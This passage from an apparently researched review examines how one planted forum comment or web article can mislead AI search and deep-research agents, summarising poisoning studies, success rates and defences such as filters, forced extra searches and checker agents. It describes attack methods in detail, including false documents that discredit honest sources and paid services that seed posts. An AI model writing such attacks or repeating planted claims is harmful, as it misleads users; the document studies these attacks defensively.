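In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested exposure directly by publishing nine articles about an invented concept on nine platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited the concept at least once. DeepSeek and Qwen never cited it. The result shows how quickly new posts can reach AI search in a data void, where they have no competition, but it is weak evidence about a crowded topic such as blenders.

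Most answers did not use the posts, even though two of the three topics were invented. Over the full week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited one of the posts and 7.5% repeated a planted phrase. These rates are lower than those given earlier for the same experiment because they include the days before a service first cited a post.

In this study's closest approximation to a single planted item, the researchers published one article about an invented product on one popular Chinese platform. They asked the ten services five questions about the product and counted 24 citations of the article. Other invented products, with up to 20 articles each, received more citations, but the increase was far less than proportional to the number of articles. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles.

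ByteDance's Doubao cited the invented concept within a day, while ChatGPT took several days. The researchers deleted all their articles on the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing them on the fifteenth, probably from stored copies. Agents may therefore still see a planted comment for a while after a moderator removes it.

How soon a planted article appeared in AI-search answers depended heavily on where it was posted. For five obscure travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a platform that AI-search services often cite and a matching article on one they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared sooner. The most successful of the rarely cited hosts needed 20 posts before any service cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

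That fits the data-void study by Guerra and colleagues, in which none of the pages on new, unsubmitted sites reached an answer. It fits less well with Germain's hot-dog article, which was posted on a personal website and reached chatbots within a day. Search engines may already have been checking that site for new pages. Google also generally presumes a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, which would help a post on an established platform but not one on a site with no history.

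Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research topic, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that the researchers had made up. This was a single purchase of 13 posts, on a topic with no honest sources, and the researchers don't treat it as an estimate of how often such services succeed.

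### Leaving out user-generated content

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to stop the agent from reading pages that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight domains, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. The agent didn't look for replacements, so its average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Another language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth on a five-point scale, and their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

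A loss of 0.04 points is weak evidence for the authors' claim in the abstract that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and would barely drop if first-hand accounts were missing. This is plausible, because a report on blenders could read just as well without owners' comments, even though those comments might be the only evidence of how the motor holds up after a year. Nobody asked users whether they found the reports less useful without such comments.

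A blocklist removes only the domains on it, so it wouldn't have stopped Germain's article or a planted page on any other small site. An agent that blocks Reddit can still explain a drug interaction, but it can't summarise what Reddit users think of a blender.

### Detecting planted text

An agent could instead keep these sites and try to filter out the planted passages. One common filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. This filter was designed to catch attacks that use strings of odd, machine-optimised words. Zhang and colleagues used perplexity and two related measures to compare 300 snippets containing their planted text with 300 ordinary snippets of the same length.

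The planted snippets were slightly less surprising than the honest ones, because a language model had written the added text and people on forums write unevenly. A filter that rejects surprising text would therefore throw out honest comments and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. Given one planted and one honest snippet, the best of the three measures would identify the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Planted comments are a small minority on most forums, so most of the comments the reversed filter removed would be honest, and they would tend to be well written.

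The researchers also considered having a language model check each snippet for signs of manipulation. They calculated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. That increase could be acceptable if the check works, but they didn't report how many planted snippets it would catch.

Human moderators face the same difficulty. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that a comment's wording isn't enough to tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one, since real users recommend restaurants too. A Reddit spokesperson replied that the company has 20 years' experience removing manipulated content and will ask accounts it suspects are automated to prove that a human runs them. Account checks can use evidence outside the text, such as posting history, which an AI agent reading a snippet usually can't see.

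### Google's spam rules

Search engines can also reduce exposure by demoting planted pages before any agent retrieves them. Google used to define spam as content designed to deceive users or to manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". A comment planted in a thread that already ranks well fitted that definition poorly, because it doesn't need to improve any page's ranking. The definition now also covers manipulation of AI responses. Google called this change a clarification in the 15 May 2026 entry of its *Latest documentation updates*.

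Google has since warned, in its guide to generative AI features, that producing many pages mainly to manipulate AI responses breaks its rule against mass-produced content. That wouldn't apply to a single comment, but Google's policy on user-generated spam covers forum posts and blog comments. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that in October Google extended its advice to site owners to include tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content or web apps.

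Enforcement is harder when the planted item is part of an honest page. Google can demote an offending site or remove it from its results, but demoting a long thread over one comment would also hide the honest comments. These rules also apply only to Google's search results, so they don't protect an agent that uses another search engine.

A more conspicuous tactic, in which a company publishes a "best of" list and puts itself first, shows some signs of change. Google's AI summaries now cite such lists 38% less, according to an analysis by Lily Ray, the search specialist who tipped off Germain (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). The drop may have causes other than the policy's new wording. Ray also found that 83% of the AI answers that cited one of these lists didn't name the company behind it. In the Cornell snippet test with one altered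 page, mentions were between half and two-thirds as common as citations, so a citation seems to have led to a mention much less often for these companies than for the invented products in the simulation.

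## How much weight a language model gives one source among several

Once the planted item is in the model's context, the probability that it moves the conclusion is P(moved | exposure), the second factor in the product. When the model reads all k items together and answers once, no rule sets the items' weights. Researchers infer them by giving a model items that disagree, changing one feature of one item, and counting how often the answer switches to the other side.

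### Relevance to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had to answer from those passages alone. Each passage met at least five opponents, which gave it a win rate:

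win rate = contests in which the model gave the passage's answer / all contests the passage entered

The researchers then had another language model edit the passages. Changes that might impress a human reader, such as added scientific references or a more objective tone, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when the edits tied the passage more closely to the question, even when the only edit was an opening sentence stating which question the text was about.

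The models tested were from 2023 and included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. When the passages were unedited, the models other than GPT-4 also tended to follow passages closer in meaning to the question more often. Because GPT-4 was an exception, newer models may not share this bias.

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, gets a planted text retrieved by making it relevant to a target question. The text contains the question itself and a made-up passage supporting a false answer. The standard version lets the attacker plant several such texts per question, so its success rates don't measure the effect of a single text.

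In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) limited PoisonedRAG to one document per question and tested it on four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). The models gave the attacker's answer to 22–46% of questions. Low relevance did not explain the failures, since the planted document ranked first in the search results 90% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The researchers' own attack ranked first only 47% of the time there, yet it succeeded about twice as often or more. Being the closest match gets a document read, but a better-written false document can succeed more often despite ranking lower.

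Copying the question also makes a document easy to spot. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed any document containing a near copy of the user's question, and the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate fell below 12% on every model and question set they tried.

### Apparent authority

Wan and colleagues showed their models bare text, without web addresses or publishers' names. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested what those names add. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, product or place that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't have learned the right answer in training. Each model chose between the two facts, first without sources and then with an invented source attached to each table. The effect of the sources is the change in probability:

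source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency over the user is 0.15.

Every model favoured a fact with a source over one without. When both facts had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

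This should work against a planted forum comment that contradicts an official page. It doesn't help the blender agent, because all ten reviews come from members of the public. The researchers also attached the labels in the experiment themselves. On a web page, the adversary can't choose the domain name unless it owns the site, but it can write anything in the text, including that a named agency confirmed the claim.

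A model's statements about its sources do not reliably show how much weight it gives them. Wan and colleagues had models rate single passages for persuasiveness, and the ratings had little to do with which passages won against others. Schuster and colleagues found a closer match when they asked models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour and stronger, but in 38 it was significantly in the opposite direction.

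The models also tended to pick one answer when nothing favoured it over the other. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which was arguably the right response to two equally plausible facts with no sources. The three OLMo-2 models gave it a probability of 1% or less, but Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%.

### Repetition and position

Schuster and colleagues found that models could switch from a more credible source's claim to a less credible source's claim when the less credible one appeared more than once. Extra training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

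Repetition mostly works against a single planted source, because honest sources that agree repeat each other's claims. But honest writers can also repeat a planted claim, as the BBC did while debunking the hot-dog ranking.

A model may also favour an item because of its position in the context. Wan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues both showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out this effect, so they did not measure how much an adversary could gain from position. Schuster and colleagues did find that models with stronger position bias had weaker source preferences, since a model that strongly favours the first item is less influenced by who wrote it.

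A deployed agent usually reads its items in one order, often the search engine's, so the bias from that order doesn't average out. The blender agent could test whether the order decided its verdict by having the model read the reviews again in reverse and checking whether the verdict changed.

### What the model learned in training

Wan and colleagues cite studies in which models largely accepted retrieved text even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Schuster and colleagues cite work in which models given conflicting texts favored the one that matched their training. These results seem to conflict, but both can be true if a lone document may override the model's training, while an added honest document that agrees with the training makes the model more likely to follow it.

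Already knowing the right answer gives a model only limited protection against a planted source. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 37.2% of questions from the HotpotQA set without any documents. When the only defence was a lenient filter, one planted document per question, which described the right answer as outdated, succeeded on 85.5% of questions. These figures add up to more than 100%, so on at least a fifth of the questions the model must have given up an answer it got right without documents.

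The agent also can't count on the model's confidence falling when sources conflict. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) varied the credibility, detail and recency of evidence. Conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the change was not statistically significant.

For a blender released last month, the model has probably learned nothing that could contradict a report of a smoking motor.

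### Detail, and reasons to doubt the other sources

How an adversary writes a false claim strongly affects how often it succeeds. Lu and colleagues tested five ways of writing one planted document on the same small models. The plain PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 22–46% of questions, and a short text asserting that the accepted answer was out of date succeeded on 28–58%. Their own documents succeeded on 61–91%. These acknowledged the accepted answer, described invented events that had overturned it, and cited authorities for the new one.

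The more successful documents gave the model a reason to discount the honest ones, such as the accusation that the maker's staff wrote the blender's five-star reviews. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers didn't control for the documents' lengths. However, asking for 25 authorities instead of 5 barely changed the result.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found a similar effect with GPT-4o mini. They had a language model repeatedly revise a false document, and scored each draft partly on how well it matched likely questions. They also tried scoring drafts on whether a stand-in model gave the false answer after reading the draft beside the correct document. In runs where the planted document was retrieved, this addition raised the attack's success rate on biomedical questions from 61.4% to 78.3%.

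They also tried two documents on GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on. In one case, Reuters reported that a plane crash injured five passengers, while the planted page said that nobody aboard was hurt and cited a nonexistent press release from an aviation authority. GPT-5 noted the conflict but favoured the planted page because it referred to official sources. It suggested that the Reuters report might be an early account.

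That seems to conflict with the finding by Wan and colleagues that added references don't help. GPT-5 may give more weight to references than older models did, or references may only help when they support a specific point in dispute. Two chosen cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers also placed the page among GPT-5's search results themselves, so the cases don't show how often it would find such a page on its own.

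### The dilution curve

The blender agent reads nine honest reviews alongside the planted one. How much the honest reviews help depends on the dilution curve, which shows how fast the planted item's success falls as honest items are added.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini five documents per biomedical question, at most one of them planted. At first the knowledge base held one document with the correct answer. They then added others that gave the same answer in different words, until there were five. They tested planted documents designed to falsify one fact and others that had to falsify many facts at once.

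| Correct documents in the knowledge base | Success, one false fact | Success, many false facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 37.6% |

The planted document succeeded less often with each increase in the number of correct documents. The total drop was about a fifth in both columns, which is small for a fivefold increase. A majority vote among documents would have rejected the planted one once the model had read two correct ones.

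The percentages count only runs in which the planted document was among the five the model read. In the main test, that happened in 757 of 1,000 runs. The attack succeeded in 593 of them, which is 78.3% of those runs but 59.3% of all runs. The model also read the planted document less often as correct documents took up places in the list, so overall success dropped by more than the table shows.

A simple way to judge the curve is to assume that every document has a fixed weight and that the chance of a false answer equals the planted document's share of the total. To produce the false answer 78.3% of the time against one correct document, the planted one must weigh about 3.6 times as much. Against four correct documents, the most that could fit beside it, it should then produce the false answer 3.6 / (3.6 + 4), or about 47%, of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which this calculation gives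 for about two correct documents.

So either GPT-4o mini often read only two or so of the correct documents, or each further copy of the same answer counted for less than the first. Chen and colleagues don't report how many correct documents the model read in each run, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Giving less weight to copies would be sensible, since a fifth restatement of one source adds little evidence. Reports from nine owners who each tested their own blender are more independent, so each one might reduce a false claim's influence more than another copy would.

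### Reading more documents

An agent can also read further down the search results. Chen and colleagues raised k from 5 to 20 and kept the single planted document. The last column here multiplies the other two rates:

| Documents read | Planted document retrieved | Success when retrieved | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

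Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in the third column to dilution. But overall success didn't fall, because a longer list is also more likely to include the planted document. The single-document version of PoisonedRAG followed the same pattern in their tests, with overall success of 39–40% at all three list lengths.

Even the third column is weak evidence of dilution. Increasing the number of documents from 5 to 20 showed the model the planted document in 194 more runs but produced only four more successes. The extra documents may have diluted its effect, or the planted documents that ranked below fifth may have been poor matches for their questions and would have failed whatever other documents the model saw.

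Most of the added documents probably couldn't have contradicted the false claim. The knowledge base in this test held one correct document per question, so a model reading 20 documents saw up to 19 honest ones, of which perhaps one gave the right answer. Similarly, if none of the nine honest blender reviews mentions the motor, none of them disputes the planted review's claim that it smokes. Dilution depends on the number of honest items that address the claim, which can be much smaller than k − k'. An agent might find more of these items by searching again for the disputed point.

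### How many planted documents each experiment used

The three attack papers from 2026 report similar success rates for very different contests.

| | Chen and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted per question | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Planted among the five read, on average | At most 1 | 2.4, 2.1 and 0.7 on three question sets | About 4.7 |
| Honest documents available per question | 1 correct, rising to 5 | About 1, 2 and 91 | Millions in total, but about 0.3 read |
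| Success | 63–78% when retrieved (one false fact) | 61–91% overall | 76% with a lenient filter |

Jung and colleagues' result for their own attack is weak evidence of how much a single planted item can do. They planted ten documents per question, and on HotpotQA about 94% of what the model read was planted. The attack's 76% success rate therefore mainly shows that models answer from what they are given.

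Lu and colleagues planted one document per question but put the documents for all 100 questions in the same index. On Natural Questions, the five documents that the model read included 2.4 planted ones on average, most of them presumably written for other questions. The index held only about one genuine passage per question. The model was therefore comparing roughly one relevant planted document with one genuine passage, as in the first row of the dilution curve, so the success rates of 86–91% don't show how often a planted document would succeed against several correct sources.

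On their third question set, MS-MARCO, which had about 91 honest passages per question, the attack succeeded less often, at 61–63%. The rate was lower because a planted document reached the model for only 66% of the questions. When the model saw one, the attack must have succeeded at least 92% of the time. This may not be a good test of dilution, because Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the 91 passages answered the question, and the model may have seen few that contradicted the false answer.

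These rates are also uncertain, because each comes from a single run of 100 questions. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, the main experiment gave 88%, while a later test with the same listed settings gave 71%. That 17-point gap is larger than both the attack's lead over the next-best attack and the drop that Chen and colleagues measured when the number of correct documents rose from one to five.

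Most of this evidence comes from small models and GPT-4o mini, and the questions had short factual answers. The curve could be steeper or flatter for a recommendation based on ten reviews.

### Items that carry instructions

A model can weigh a false claim against its other sources. If one review falsely reports a smoking motor, the model still has the other nine reviews to compare it with. A planted instruction is meant to replace that weighing, which is like changing the formula for an average instead of one of the values. If the model follows the instruction, the number of honest reviews makes no difference.

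The dilution curve therefore doesn't describe instructions well. What matters is whether the model obeys, and this varies widely between models. Jung and colleagues tested one planted document per question in two forms, one carrying an instruction and the other falsely claiming that the accepted answer was out of date. These are the success rates on HotpotQA when the agent re-sorted its search results by relevance, a step that did little to stop either form:

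| Model | Instruction | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 80.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 62.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.4% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.3% | 48.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted instructions far better than the others, while GPT-5.4-mini did no better than the open models. Both are among their makers' smaller models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models.

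Instructions are also easier to filter out, because ordinary web pages rarely contain instructions to a language model. When Jung and colleagues replaced the re-sorting step with a safety model that screened each document, the instruction succeeded on 38.3% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini, about half as often as before. The false claim still succeeded on 75.2%. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the detector and caught 27.6% of the documents containing instructions, but only 2.6% of their own persuasive documents.

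Resisting planted instructions only partly protects a model against false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the attacker's answer in about one in seven runs with a planted instruction and in nearly half of the runs with a false claim. A developer who tests an agent only with planted instructions could therefore badly underestimate how far one false review can move its conclusion.

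## Whether further searching corrects the error

The blender agent reads its ten reviews and answers. When an agent that can search the web reads that a motor smoked in the first week, it can look for other reports of the fault and drop the claim if the evidence goes against it.

For that to work, the agent has to find evidence that refutes the planted claim before it answers, and then it has to give the claim up. *DRNOISE* (2026), a study of research agents, splits the chance of a false answer accordingly. If r is the chance that the agent finds a refutation, then

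P(false answer) = (1 − r) × P(false | no refutation found) + r × P(false | refutation found)

Suppose an agent finds a refutation in 60% of runs. It gives the false answer in 20% of those runs and 90% of the others, so its overall error rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 48%. More searching can help the agent find a refutation more often, but even an agent that always found one would still give the false answer in 20% of runs.

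### One false article at the top of the results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested search agents in four invented worlds. GPT-5 generated 77 websites with 15,476 articles about laws, companies and studies that don't exist, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly at least twice in four tries without searching, which left 587 questions.

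Each agent could run searches and open articles for up to 100 rounds. In the attacked runs, software put one false article at the top of the first list of ten results. One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up compliance review and called $2.5 million a common mistake.

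| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Fall as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results don't measure the article's effect.

The agents did little extra searching when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question (searches and opened articles combined) without the false article and 6.61 with it. Extra calls didn't guarantee a right answer. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls and still put a series of regulatory events in the wrong order.

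On the penalty question, GPT-4o opened only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including true ones that refuted the false one, and still gave the same wrong figure.

The models' accuracy collapsed even though the prompt told every agent to be skeptical and compare sources. Their stated confidence stayed high, so a developer can't rely on a rule that sends the agent back to search whenever its confidence is low.

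In a small test of 50 questions from one world, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Each question came up in both conditions, so someone who saw the clean version first may have remembered the answer. Still, the result shows that the agents had enough evidence available to answer most of the questions.

### One unreliable page at the end of the results

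In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) appended the text of one unreliable page to that of five real pages from Google results. They wrote 300 questions an ordinary user might ask, 60 in each of five categories: false claims, product promotion, biased statements, harmful advice and planted instructions. An attack succeeded if the answer did the specific harm the page was designed to cause, such as recommending the promoted product. Without the page, an average of 0.81% of agents' answers did that harm.

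The researchers tested 17 models and three agent designs. The simplest design searches once, using the user's exact words. In the second, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. The third is a deep-research agent that splits up the question, reviews what it has found and searches again if necessary. The bad page appeared only in the results of the first search, so later searches had a chance to correct it. These are the attack success rates for some of the models:

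| Model | One search | Up to three searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | – |

The attack success rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell by 33 percentage points between the simplest design, a single search, and the most elaborate, deep research. Nearly half of that fall came from planted instructions, whose success rate dropped from 88.9% to 9.4%. The rate for false claims fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%, so the extra steps gave much less protection against false claims like the blender seller's.

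The two GPT-5 models did far better than the rest of this group, but deep research didn't help GPT-5-mini. Its rate was 4.9% when it chose its own searches and 16.1% in the deep-research design. That design gives each part of the question to a copy of the one-search agent, so a mistake in one partial answer may carry over into the final answer.

The high rates for weaker models are partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if the bad page had worked on Qwen3-8B and the same agent had answered safely without it. This filter removed 69–93% of the candidates, depending on the category. The 90.5% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often any given bad page would work on any given question.

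### Why the two results differ

The two experiments used mostly different models, but both included GPT-5. One false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy by nearly three-quarters in the invented worlds, while one bad page misled it in 5–18% of runs with real search results, so the choice of models can't explain that gap.

The studies also differ in where they placed the bad page. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the top result as the best evidence, but they tested only the top position. Dong and colleagues varied the position, and their page succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini in 94.6% of runs when it came first, 90.1% when it was in the middle and 90.5% when it came last. These differences are small, but with rates already near 90%, a better position could not have raised them much.

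Rank could matter more when an agent chooses which pages to open. The agents in the invented worlds first saw only titles and snippets, whereas the search tool in the other experiment supplied the full text of every page. Models differ a lot in which pages they open. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added true pages that answered a slightly different question from the user's. Snippets from these pages appeared in all 100 runs examined for each of two models, but Tongyi Deep Research opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in two. On that set of questions, Tongyi's accuracy fell by 17.3 points and Gemini's by 3.3.

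The experiments also used different measures. Accuracy falls whenever an agent gives a wrong answer or no answer, while attack success counts only the harm the page was meant to cause. An agent that is confused by a bad page but doesn't repeat its claim lowers accuracy without counting as a successful attack.

A model answering real questions can also draw on what it already knows about products, medicines and publishers, whereas in an invented world it has only the articles. Some of the questions put to real search engines were close to the invented-world case, such as one about the side effects of "Neurozap", apparently an invented migraine drug. GPT-5 did worse on the false-claims category than on the others, with an attack success rate of 35.6% in the one-search design.

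Finally, the right answers in the invented worlds were often hard to assemble. Many questions required facts from several sources, and GPT-5 missed about a third of the answers even without the false article. A false article that states a complete answer has an advantage on such questions. Neither experiment varied this difficulty alone, but *DRNOISE* did, using newer models.

### Models released in 2026

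All the models in those two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer, stronger models might have solved the problem. The 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* are a hard test of that idea. In one, the agent must find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single true document names the supplier, but the agent can work it out from certificates and delivery records, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. In the attacked runs, the researchers added one short trade review that named the wrong supplier. They didn't set where it appeared in the search results.

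| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Right answers replaced by the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model had solved without the false document. It is close to a flip rate but isn't corrected for reruns. A second research agent running GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%, so the result doesn't depend on one agent design.

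When the false document was present, GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks on which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. It found at least one relevant true record every time, but usually stopped before it had enough of them to work out the answer.

When GPT-5.4 received every record directly, with no searching, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. Most of the damage in the search test therefore seems to come from how the agent gathers evidence. Evidence gathering doesn't explain all of the damage, though, because in some runs the agent had already retrieved a clear refutation and still gave the false answer.

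The researchers also tested whether the truth was at a disadvantage because the honest sources only implied it. In the single attacked run used as the baseline, GPT-5.4 solved 12 tasks. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer, the model solved 63. This supports the idea that a planted item does the most damage when the honest sources imply the answer without stating it. If so, a single review saying that a motor smoked would be harder to correct with warranty statistics and repair logs than with another review saying that it didn't.

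A simple model from the same study shows why a larger search allowance may not help. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes m steps, and that the agent has a chance s of stopping at each step. If it gives the false answer whenever it stops early, then

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 30% chance of stopping at each of four necessary steps, it gives the false answer 76% of the time. Allowing more than four steps doesn't change this, because the agent stops before reaching the limit. The formula applies to an idealised agent that makes progress with every search and always drops a refuted claim. A real agent can also make searches that lead nowhere or keep a claim after finding it refuted.

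*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller but still large effect on long research reports. The researchers ran two open-source research agents with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. One misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion, rather than only mentioning it, from 0% to 54.7% on average. Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports after receiving one such document, which the researchers supplied as a file because they couldn't alter Google's search results.

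Models with higher general capability scores weren't reliably more resistant. With three planted documents, the adoption rate was highest for the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, in one agent and for the weakest, Intern-S1-Pro, in the other.

There is also evidence that newer models do better. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports that drift under poisoned content averaged 42.5% for five newer models, compared with 58.4% for an older group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure, at 26.3%. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which describes an attack with three planted sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of 18 fabricated tools and GPT-5.5 accepted 16. The probe was small, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

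Newer models resist planted sources somewhat better on average, but a model's release date is a poor guide to how well it will resist. So is a good score on one test, as GPT-5's results in the two earlier experiments show. Developers have released stronger models since these studies, and those would need the same tests before anyone could call the problem solved.

### Making the agent search more

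If agents stop searching too early, a developer could require them to continue, which lowered the attack success rate in tests by Dong and colleagues. The rate was 49.9% when agents were forced to make three searches and 36.7% when they were forced to make nine. It stayed near 74% when agents could choose how much to search.

Even with three times as many forced searches, more than a third of the attacks succeeded. The setup made it easier for the agent to recover, since the bad page appeared only in the first search. In a separate test with exactly three forced searches, the attack succeeded more often when the page appeared in the third.

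Zhu and colleagues saw a much larger timing effect with their default of three planted documents. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were present before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived partway through, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An adversary can't easily control this timing, but a developer could require at least one more search after the last new claim enters the agent's notes.

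Further searches can also fail to find anything useful. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 19 claims for which the first search had missed part of the evidence, although the document collection contained all of it. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in any of the study's data sets. One agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim but delivered no more of the necessary evidence than a single search.

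An error is also harder to remove once the agent has committed to it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that agents rarely checked a false claim after adopting it, and didn't always recover when they did. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) studied wrong answers that came from the model itself. One model lost 16.1 points of accuracy when the conversation already included a confident wrong answer, even though it had the passages containing the right one. A separate check that starts without the earlier conclusion might avoid this.

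Another option is to return more results per search. Dong and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the number of real results increased. However, their software added the planted page to every list, so the test didn't account for longer lists being more likely to include such a page. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of correct documents that agents found after a misleading hint by 8.6 percentage points.

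### Warnings and page filters

Dong and colleagues found that the simplest defence, a sentence in the prompt warning the agent that some websites are unreliable, had little effect. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence helped GPT-5.4 somewhat more, raising the number of attacked tasks it solved from 12 to 28 out of 100.

Two more specific prompts raised that number to 67 and 64. They told the agent to distinguish summaries from the records underneath them, which is the distinction that exposes the planted documents in this test. The researchers use these prompts to find out what the model can do, not as a fair test of a defence. An adversary who knew about such a prompt could plant a fake record instead of a summary.

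Zhu and colleagues tried a verification prompt and also a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. They tested both on the open-source agent DeerFlow, again with three planted documents. The ranges cover the three models:

| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
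| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences together worked best for two of the models, but for Intern-S1-Pro the combination gave 62%, worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could retrieve the planted documents again and count them as support.

A filter removes suspicious pages before the agent reads them. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge the search results. It caught 44.2% of the bad pages and roughly halved the attack success rate for the two agents they tested. Most of the pages it caught were easy to spot, because the researchers hadn't asked for stealthy ones. When they asked for more persuasive pages in another test, the attack succeeded more often.

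GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, yet it followed most of them when answering a question. Zhu and colleagues found the same gap in newer models. Five models with search access judged all 5,933 of the misleading documents to be false, because the researchers had revised or discarded any document that didn't get a unanimous verdict. But three of those five models also ran the research agents, which adopted the false conclusions. Checking one page at a time, with a search for each, can catch claims that the same model would accept in the middle of a long task, but it adds a model call and at least one search per page.

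An agent that notices a bad page may still use it. Dong and colleagues examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning from 842 attacked runs. The attack succeeded in 15% of the runs in which the model discussed the credibility of its sources and in 35% of those in which it didn't. But the attack was no less successful when there was an explicit warning about the bad page, succeeding in 19% of the runs with a warning and 14% of those without one.

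## Summaries of reviews, product rankings and discussion threads

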